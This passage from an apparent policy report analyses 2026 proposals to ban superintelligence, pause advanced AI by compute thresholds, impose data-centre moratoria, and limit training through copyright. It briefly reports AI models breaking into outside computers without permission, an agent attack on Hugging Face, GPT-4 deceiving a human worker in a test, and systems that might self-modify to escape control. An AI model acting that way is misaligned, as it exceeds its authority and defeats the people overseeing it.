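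The alliance of left and right has also continued. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, the campaign group ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

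### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. Some news outlets reported that it was introduced on 3 September, but Sanders' office called it "forthcoming legislation" in a press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

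The definition changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains. On the same day, Sanders's office described the targets as systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, so the announcement already contained two definitions.

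The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's own text in the same way, as does an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The standard in the bill as unveiled is therefore "exceed", while the earlier summary used "match or exceed".

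The difference could decide whether a company would be breaking the law today. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the definition Sanders and Casar published the same day might have covered Astra. The later wording would cover it only if it were better than humans in most domains.

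Both versions also contain a takeover test, which a system meets if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill on federal testing, S. 2938, uses its own definition, which requires several abilities at once.

| Text | Standard | Range | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
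| S. 2938 (2025) | Matches or exceeds humans | Most domains or tasks | *And* can work alone for long periods and might modify itself to escape control |
| Sanders and Casar's summary (3 September 2026) | Matches or exceeds humans | A broad range of domains or tasks | *Or* could disempower humanity |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (23 September 2026) | Exceeds humans | Most domains or tasks | *Or* could destroy or disempower humanity |

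The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Companies that broke the ban would face what the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Sanders and Casar would also pause work on "advanced AI", and they went back to compute to define it. Their section-by-section summary sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to Stan. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only imposes duties such as testing and reporting above it.

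The example cluster would reach this threshold on its third day, after using about $14 million of computing at $2 per accelerator-hour. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025, so the pause would stop many companies well behind the frontier. It would still have allowed DeepSeek-V3, which took about a third of the threshold amount.

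The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. These are administrative conditions, so the length of the pause would depend heavily on who was running the government. A Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong the pause for years without voting to extend it, while a president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and write lax rules. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, most of its agencies joined the following March with staff and rules already in place. The new department would instead have to hire AI experts in competition with the companies it regulated.

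After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Some people in the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

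### Which systems would count

Anyone applying the bill would first have to decide which humans to compare a system with. Chatbots already beat the average adult at translation, school mathematics and many writing tasks. A court using the average adult as the standard might find that models now on sale exceed it in most domains that involve only a computer. Probably no current system exceeds the best human expert in most domains.

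The choice of test also matters. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of real computer-based projects in fields such as architecture and video game development. The best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5% of the projects, although AI systems were already scoring highly on narrower tests. Models have improved a great deal since, but a regulator could still reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it tested them on exam questions or paid work.

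Suppose a system is superhuman at mathematics and at breaking into computers but poor at everything else. On a list of ten domains that includes both skills, it exceeds humans in two and is legal. If the regulator divides mathematics into ten branches and hacking into five, the same system exceeds humans in 15 of 23 domains and counts as a superintelligence.

The takeover test suits such a system better, since an AI that could overthrow a government by hacking would meet it even if it did other tasks badly. But nobody can have an AI attempt a takeover to find out. The botnet that Amodei fears would be a disaster, but even that would not disempower humanity. For lesser dangers, the new department would supervise the removal of abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Hacking takes the same skill with or without the computer owner's permission, so this could also deprive defenders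 of a tool for finding their own weaknesses.

A model might be harmless in a chat window but dangerous once somebody connects it to a web browser, a bank account and a thousand copies of itself. Many agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and testing one alone might have revealed little. The summary of 3 September addressed this problem fairly well by including systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level, but the press release of 23 September omits that phrase. A court might still treat the model and its tools as a single system, and a customer who connected them could then count as the developer of a superintelligence. To be safe, regulators would have to test each model with the best tools available and repeat the tests as the tools improved.

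A developer might also finish a run in good faith and discover months later that the model can do something forbidden. American courts are reluctant to imprison people who didn't know the facts that made their conduct illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that to convict a man of possessing an unregistered machine gun, prosecutors had to prove he knew his rifle could fire automatically. The same reasoning here would protect honest developers, but it would also give developers a reason to avoid finding out what their models can do. Sanders and Casar want the department to monitor frontier systems at every stage, which would reduce that incentive. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which is possible while the developer has the only copies but not after thousands of people have downloaded the parameters.

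According to Roll Call, the bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions. Casar described this part of the bill as a ban on systems with these characteristics, but Stan reports that the sponsors' summary describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A literal ban would cover systems far less capable than superintelligence. GPT-4 deceived a human worker in a pre-release test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as a high risk for help with biological weapons. The department would have to define how much deception or weapons help to allow, or else outlaw much of what is on the market.

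### Predicting what a run will produce

A ban on developing superintelligence has to take effect before training ends, because afterwards the forbidden system exists. The regulator therefore needs a forecast.

Developers can predict some aspects of a model's performance well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also forecast GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Other abilities were harder to predict. Larger models had been getting worse at a test that asked whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

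Those forecasts also depended on small models that could already do part of the task. No small model can overthrow the government of even a tiny country, so forecasters have no trend to extend to the takeover test.

A regulator could instead stop a run at intervals and test the unfinished model, since developers routinely save copies during training. If the example cluster stopped for testing at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and at every doubling after that, a 100-day run would have six tests, around days 3, 6, 12, 23, 46 and 93. Each test would need enough margin to allow for the model's improvement over another doubling. This is much easier than predicting the result of the whole run before it starts, but it assumes that the tests reveal what the model can do. Westover and Sheffield argued that they may not in their response to Amodei's plan.

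Even under a ban on superintelligence, officials have to know which training runs to stop, and compute is the obvious way to choose them. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the number of operations determines who needs a charter, and the department then judges capability. This resembles Heim and Koessler's idea of compute as a first filter, and it lets through the same models, such as DeepSeek's R1. If a future model like R1 were superintelligent, building it would be a crime under the bill, but no compute rule would have required the developer to seek permission first.

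Regulators could also look at how a company does its research. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Inspectors can find out whether people or models are designing a company's experiments more easily than they can predict the outcome. But a rule that forbids only work "without human input" would be easy to evade, because a company could keep one employee to approve whatever the models proposed. Amodei's suggestion avoids this loophole because companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor, even with people in charge.

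### What a ban would cost

The most obvious drawback is the loss of medical and scientific discoveries. Casar answered that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". His answer is convincing for specialised scientific models. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model that helped win its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train, which is about 1/3,000 of the bill's threshold for advanced AI.

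His answer works less well for general-purpose models, which many scientists now use and which would stop improving during the pause. The precursor list is also a problem for medicine because designing drugs requires some of the same biological knowledge as designing weapons.

Superintelligence might find cures that people and weaker systems never would. The prohibition in the 2025 statement can end, so society would only postpone these cures. Sanders and Casar's ban is permanent, so society would give them up unless Congress changed the law. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept that easily, but for those who put the danger at a few per cent, the permanent ban is much harder to justify than the statement, particularly if they or their families are ill.

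Axios reports that some critics regard warnings of an AI apocalypse as another form of hype for the industry and would rather discuss the technology's effects on ordinary people. Sanders's office anticipated this objection by pointing to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside computers without permission. Those incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of current models, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. Still, a company that can't contain a current agent has little reason to be confident that it could contain a smarter one.

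The usual objection is that a pause would let rivals abroad get ahead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't answer the objection about China.

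To address development by foreign rivals, Sanders and Casar's bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and using export controls to prevent its development abroad. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. The two signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, so rivals can make such agreements. But that treaty required both sides to give up their missiles, whereas the bill would bind American companies before China had agreed to anything.

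The 1987 treaty also worked because inspectors could count missiles and watch their destruction. Under a treaty against superintelligence, inspectors would have nothing to count until a superintelligence existed, so in practice they would have to count chips and measure training compute, as MIRI proposes. The international version of the ban would then look much like a compute cap.

None of this is close to becoming law. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass. Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both houses. Democrats did so in November, but the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He also ordered his administration to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial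 intelligence" in official documents. If that usage lasts, any American ban on superintelligence will need to define the term very clearly, because it could otherwise apply to ordinary chatbots.

### The protests of 14 November

Stop the AI Race, Michaël Trazzi's group, has moved from asking companies for a pledge to asking governments for a ban. On 14 November 2026, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a treaty between the United States and China prohibiting superintelligence, the Greek news site enikos.gr reported, citing Agence France-Presse. The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. It chose the date because Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet the following Thursday at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen.

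Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the protest, said it addressed the two presidents because if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. A treaty would deal with this problem better than Trazzi's original pledge, which bound no government. But Trump and Xi are harder to persuade than a chief executive, and the hotline that came out of their September meeting doesn't restrict anyone's research.

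The San Francisco crowd was less than half the size of the one in July. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student, told Agence France-Presse that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but that there would be silence if it stopped.

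## Moratoria on data centres and supercomputers

Opposition to data centres is much broader than the protest at OpenAI's headquarters, where about 150 people demanded a ban on superintelligence. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that one in three Americans approve of the fast pace of construction and that most would oppose a data centre in their own community, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

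Most of this opposition has little to do with AI risk. People who live near proposed sites worry about electricity bills, water, air pollution, noise and the loss of land. National campaigns mostly make the same complaints. In December 2025, Food & Water Watch and more than 230 other groups wrote to Congress asking for a national moratorium, mainly because of energy costs, water and the climate. 198 methods' online petition *Unplug AI with a big data center moratorium* asks for a nationwide moratorium along with state and local action "to protect our climate and communities".

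A company could satisfy many of these opponents by paying for its own power lines, recycling its water and building in an empty desert, where it could still train any model. A cleaner power plant would do nothing for people who fear superintelligence, and they have no reason to object to a data centre that only stores bank records. The two groups have a common interest because frontier training needs so much electricity. The example cluster of 100,000 accelerators draws about 150 megawatts with its cooling, so a town that refuses the power plant also prevents the training run from happening there.

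### The turbines of Colossus

xAI began running Colossus, its supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024, and later trained Grok 4 there. To get electricity sooner than the grid could supply it, the company brought in as many as 35 gas turbines without air permits, according to International Business Times Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, calculated that they could emit more than 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which help form smog. A patients' charity had already named Memphis the asthma capital of the United States.

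In June 2025 the law centre gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. xAI removed 20 turbines and got permits for the other 15, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed against the permit. That December, the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to end the appeal at a seven-hour hearing attended by hundreds of people, the Tri-State Defender reported. The board considered the dispute moot. xAI had pointed to data showing no high pollution levels near the site, according to Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025).

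By then the company was already using the same method across the state line. In November 2025, people in Southaven, Mississippi, began complaining about noise from turbines that power a second supercomputer, Colossus 2, about a mile away in Memphis. The border made it harder for some of the people affected to object. According to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, Tennessee residents have no say in Mississippi's permits, and about 94% of those within five miles of the plant are Black, compared with 52% in the county as a whole.

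The legal dispute is about whether a turbine on a trailer needs an air permit. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines didn't need one because they were mobile and would run for less than a year. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines need permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The NAACP sued on 14 April over 27 turbines. It is seeking penalties of up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026).

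The plant kept growing during the lawsuit. Reuters counted 59 turbines in July, and there were 69 by October, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Reuters calculated that 30 of the 59, running at 80% of capacity, could emit nearly 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 25 times the amount at which a plant normally needs a federal permit.

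In June the Justice Department asked the court to throw the case out, arguing that Colossus 2 matters to national security because the armed forces use Grok, including in operations against Iran. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October, writing that she did not consider those concerns "relevant" to the case, as quoted in Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request for dismissal and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. That ruling removes xAI's main defence, but she has not yet decided whether to stop the turbines while the case continues. The government asked for permission to appeal on 30 November, according to Setty (2026), *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

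The campaigners have had less success with the permanent power plant. Mississippi approved 41 turbines for it in March 2026, three weeks after the only public hearing. The law centre appealed, but the state's permit board upheld the permit after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). That month, researchers using a NASA satellite estimated that nitrogen oxide emissions since February had averaged about 19 times the level expected under the permit (Myers, *Study*). The permit is for the permanent plant, so the estimate mainly shows how much dirtier the temporary one has been. The company said in August that it would replace the temporary turbines, but that this could take a year or more (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). Mississippi has let some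 of them run for five months beyond the usual twelve.

In two years, the campaign has got 20 turbines removed and obtained permits and a favourable ruling on the law. It hasn't stopped either supercomputer, and the NAACP isn't trying to. The NAACP wants xAI to follow the ordinary permit process, after which the company could train a model of any size.

### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

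Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a single federal law to address both kinds of concern. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with the same provisions and nine Democratic cosponsors on 24 June. Sanders' office states in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the purpose is to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

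The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first covers sites of any size that are used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The second covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, whatever they compute, if they also have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack, the cabinet that holds the machines. Two eight-chip H100 servers in a rack are enough to pass 20 kilowatts. Press reports have described the bill as covering data centres above 20 megawatts, which is only part of the definition.

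The power test therefore covers some machines unrelated to chatbots. El Capitan, the government supercomputer in California that simulates nuclear weapons, is liquid-cooled and draws about 30 megawatts. The bill has no exemption for government machines, so it would block an upgrade to El Capitan. A 30-megawatt data centre with air-cooled racks would not be covered unless it did large-scale AI work.

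Connected sites under common control count as one, so developers can't avoid the size limit by splitting a project. Microsoft found this gap in a Dutch national rule that restricts very large data centres to two locations. In January 2026 the company won approval for a project divided into three towers, each below the Dutch size limit, according to CNA's *Where authorities are restricting data centres amid AI boom*.

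Under the moratorium, construction or upgrading could not "commence or proceed" from the day the bill became law, so companies would have to stop work on half-finished sites and could not start new ones. The bill doesn't define upgrading. If it includes replacing old accelerators with better ones, the moratorium would freeze the computing power of every AI site in the country. If it covers only the building and its power supply, owners could keep installing faster chips.

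To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet three sets of conditions, and one of those laws would have to state expressly that it is over.

| Subject | What the new laws must ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | Federal approval before release, to protect workers' welfare, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" |
| The economy | Policies to prevent job losses from AI, and a share of AI companies' wealth for the public |
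| New or upgraded data centres | No increase in consumers' bills, no harm to the climate or environment, local power to approve or reject, no subsidies, union jobs |

Some of these conditions are nearly impossible to meet if read literally, because almost any large power user adds to greenhouse gas emissions and no policy can prevent every job loss from a new technology. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law even if the conditions were unmet, so in practice they are a list of what the sponsors want in return for lifting it.

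The safety condition has a more serious gap. It applies to products before their release, so it would not have covered the OpenAI prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Congress could meet every condition in the bill and still leave companies free to train and use such a model internally.

The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also describes the bill's aim less dramatically than the bill itself does. Its *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) refers to "long-term economic and social stability", while the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) refers to the future of humanity.

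The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly figures on each AI data centre's energy, water, emissions, noise, chemicals, wages and finances, and could send inspectors or issue subpoenas to check them. The figures would not cover the number of accelerators or what they are training, which a regulator worried about frontier models would most want to know. Outsiders could at least estimate the number of accelerators from the energy figures.

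The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would require at home. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, presents the ban as a way to promote "global AI safety coordination". Probably no country now has laws that require approval for AI products, prevent job losses and guarantee union labour in data centres, so the ban would at first apply to almost every country, including close allies.

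When Sanders introduced the bill, the Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber (AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026)). The House referred its version to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no other action. Both versions lapse in January unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

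### What 20 megawatts can train

Lawmakers set moratorium limits in megawatts, while the other demands use FLOP. Converting between the two shows how much training a power limit would cover. An H100 in a server needs about 1.3 kilowatts, or roughly 1.5 with cooling and other equipment, so a 20-megawatt site can run about 13,000 accelerators. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, as in the example cluster, the site performs about 5.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

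| Power | Accelerators | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | 13,000 | 22 days | 217 days | 3 years |
| 50 megawatts | 33,000 | 9 days | 87 days | 14 months |
| 495 megawatts | 330,000 | 21 hours | 9 days | 44 days |

A site just under 20 megawatts could repeat GPT-4's training run in about a month and a half, but would need three years to match the largest known run. No developer that wants to stay at the frontier would accept that delay, so a 20-megawatt limit covers essentially all frontier training at a single site. The limit loosens as chips improve. With accelerators that did twice as much work per watt, the same site would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under four months.

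The last row is the capacity of the 27 turbines in the original complaint of the NAACP's lawsuit about smog. If Judge Brown orders xAI to switch them off and it can't find other electricity, xAI will lose enough power to repeat Grok 4's training run in six weeks.

Power limits can't separate training from inference, since the same accelerators do both. A 20-megawatt building that answers hospital queries all day falls under the same rule as one that trains a frontier model. Neighbours hear the same turbine noise in either case, so the distinction makes no difference to them. People who want to restrict only dangerous training have more reason to object. However, Barnett argues that governments may eventually have to control inference, once models can speed up AI research, and this makes the broad limits easier to defend.

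### State and local moratoria

Lawmakers in at least 11 states introduced bills to temporarily ban data centres in early 2026, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Vermont's S.205 would have stopped new projects until July 2030, and New York's S.9144 was one of four bills that also called for a state study of data centres' effects. South Dakota's senators shelved their state's bill in committee. Maine's legislature went furthest that spring, passing an 18-month moratorium on data centres above 20 megawatts with votes from both parties. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, saying she supported a moratorium in principle but wanted an exception for one project in the town of Jay.

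New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. In June its legislature passed a bill to halt those above 20 megawatts for one year. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed an executive order on 14 July with a threshold of 50 megawatts, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. For up to a year, the state will not issue discretionary environmental permits for such sites unless it had already accepted the application as complete. Officials will use the time to write standards on energy, water and air, and Hochul's office says the halt will end when they finish. The order sets no AI safety conditions, so a company that meets the new standards could train any model there.

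A moratorium may have little effect, as one in Texas showed. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a halt to approvals in September, two months before he stood for re-election. According to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026), an automated state system kept issuing construction permits for a month, and officials then had to suspend 17 of them. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who went on to win, called the moratorium a scam that he would probably lift after the election. The state resumed its reviews on 16 November, although the grid operator's reports, which Abbott had given as the reason for the halt, were not due until 10 December (UA.News, *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*).

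Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium that would last until the legislature can meet and pass protections. She takes office in January, and developers have until then to get permits. SpaceX already has a permit for a $24 billion computing centre in the Rio Grande valley, with gas turbines that will supply about 750 megawatts. That is enough for 500,000 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each.

Cities and counties have moved faster than states. Sanders' office counted more than 100 local moratoria by March, and by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*. Many of these places have never had a frontier developer apply to build there.

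| Place | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Up to one year without new permits, from 50 megawatts | In force since July 2026 |
| Texas | Halt to state approvals | Lifted on 16 November 2026 |
| Maine | 18 months, above 20 megawatts | Vetoed |
| Monterey Park, California | Permanent ban | Voters approved it in June 2026 |
| Springfield, Missouri | City moratorium | In force, with an extension to February expected |
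| Benton County, Missouri | County moratorium | Judge blocked it in October 2026 |
| Hill County, Texas | County moratorium | Repealed after two weeks |
| Amsterdam | No new or larger data centres until at least 2030 | In force since April 2025 |
| Dublin | Grid operator refused new connections from 2021 | Ended in December 2025 |

Local moratoria often fail because the local government lacks the power to adopt them. Texas counties, unlike cities, generally can't control land use. After a developer sued Hill County for $100 million, the commissioners voted unanimously to withdraw its moratorium, and the developer settled for $100,000 in legal fees. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a company argues that the county had already confirmed its right to build a 750-megawatt project, on which it says it has spent more than $11 million. Springfield's moratorium has survived so far because a judge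 found the developer had not shown irreparable harm, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026).

The rules that replace a moratorium can also create new problems. New data centres around Dublin must now provide their own power generation. This protects other customers' supply, but Dublin could face a problem like Southaven's if the new generators burn gas.

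### Whether a building freeze would slow AI

The simplest objection is that companies can keep training in the data centres they already have. Oracle had finished six of the eight buildings at the Abilene campus by September, with a capacity of 618 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate. On the assumptions above, that is enough for about 412,000 accelerators, which could perform 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days, nearly three times Grok 4's total. The federal bill would stop work on the last two buildings but would not affect the first six.

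Supporters can reply that they want to slow growth in training compute. Epoch AI attributes 40% of that growth to larger numbers of chips, so if the number in the largest run stopped rising, the yearly increase would fall from fivefold to about 2.6-fold (5<sup>0.6</sup>). If the ban on upgrades also kept out faster chips, it would fall to about 1.7-fold (5<sup>0.33</sup>), all of it from longer runs. For a while, companies could get round the freeze by moving accelerators from inference to training. The moratorium would therefore probably have little effect in its first year and considerably more after several, provided that "upgrading" includes new chips.

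A freeze in one place may also send construction elsewhere. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, told Reuters that New York's halt would probably push investment out of the state. John Carrington, head of the generator supplier ERock, said that Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia were ready to take projects if Texas tightened its rules, according to Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम*. A move to another state would satisfy residents who want clean air and quiet, but it would do nothing for people who want to slow frontier AI, because a model trained in Oklahoma is as dangerous as one trained in New York.

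A national moratorium would stop companies from moving projects between states, and the sponsors intend the export ban to stop them from moving abroad. The ban would make it much harder for American companies to build in Europe or the Gulf. It would work less well against China, which already gets round American chip controls. Other countries shut out by the ban would also have a strong reason to buy from Huawei. If they did, the United States would lose some of the control over the chip supply that MIRI's treaty and similar plans depend on.

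A shortage of computing power would also favour companies that already own it. If a freeze doubled rental prices from $2 per accelerator-hour, a start-up would need another $140 million for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, while a company with its own clusters could carry on at its old cost or rent out spare machines at a profit. Even the prospect of a moratorium benefits the largest developers, since they can get permits and start building before it begins, as SpaceX has in Texas. A strict ban on upgrades would restrict the owners too, but it wouldn't help newcomers catch up. The bill's requirement that AI companies share their wealth with the public might compensate for this, but only after Congress had ended the moratorium.

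In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution make a different criticism, that halting construction doesn't hold companies to account for what they do. This applies to New York's order, which places no requirements on companies' models. It applies less well to the federal bill, whose sponsors want to block new data centres until Congress passes rules for AI products. That tactic depends on companies wanting new data centres more than they dislike the rules, which seems likely given how much they are spending on construction.

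### Jobs and taxes

Towns that turn data centres away give up construction work, permanent jobs and tax income. The number of permanent jobs is easy to exaggerate. Oracle representatives promised 1,000 at the Abilene campus, while the Texas Tribune estimated that it would take about 100 people to run. Even 1,000 jobs is a small number for a site that will cost $32 billion. Average rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50% in a year, to about $2,600 a month, though the data centre may not be the only cause.

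Construction employs far more people, but only for a few years at each site. Many of these workers belong to unions, which is presumably why the federal bill requires union labour once building resumes. Representative André Carson of Indiana, one of its cosponsors, accepts that data centres can create good union jobs but says they could also eliminate jobs (Office of Rep. André Carson's *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026)). He is weighing construction jobs against jobs that AI models may replace, and most workers in those jobs live far from the data centres.

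Taxes are a stronger argument for building. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than anywhere else in the world and collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from them. But many states and towns waive much of the tax to attract projects. Hochul wants to repeal New York's sales tax exemption for large data centres, and the town of Starbase, where SpaceX plans its $24 billion centre, scheduled a public hearing for 9 December on cutting the project's property tax. A moratorium costs a government much less than the size of the investment suggests if it has already waived most of the tax.

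## Copyright as a limit on training

Copyright could deny AI developers the text, pictures and music they train on, much as a data-centre moratorium would deny them buildings and electricity. PauseAI, whose main demand is a treaty to pause frontier training, also wants governments to ban training on copyrighted material. It says the ban would help with copyright issues, slow the growth of inequality, and slow progress towards superintelligence.

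Taken literally, PauseAI's proposed ban on training on copyrighted material goes further than creators' campaigns do. Copyright arises automatically when somebody writes a text or takes a photograph, and in most countries it lasts for decades after the author's death, so the ban would cover nearly every web page. It would also stop a newspaper from selling its archive to OpenAI for training, because PauseAI makes no exception for licensed work. PauseAI may have meant to ban only the use of unlicensed work, but that would slow AI much less.

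### What creators have asked for

Most creators' campaigns call for consent, payment and disclosure. The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from the AI company Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Training on 22 October 2024. The signatories call the unlicensed use of creative works for training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and say it "must not be permitted". They don't object to training under a licence.

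Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* reports that the statement began with 10,000 signatures. Three days later it had more than 30,000, according to the Authors Guild (2024), an American writers' association that helped collect them. Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer* later put the total at nearly 50,000. Anyone can sign, so the total doesn't show how many professional creators agree, though the signers include the novelist James Patterson and Radiohead's Thom Yorke.

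British campaigners opposed a government proposal, made in December 2024, to let AI developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, newspapers across the country carried the same front page for a campaign called Make It Fair. The campaign accused ministers of favouring big technology companies and asked readers to write to their MPs, so there is no signature total to compare with Newton-Rex's. That May, more than 400 artists, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, signed a letter asking the prime minister to make developers disclose which works they had used.

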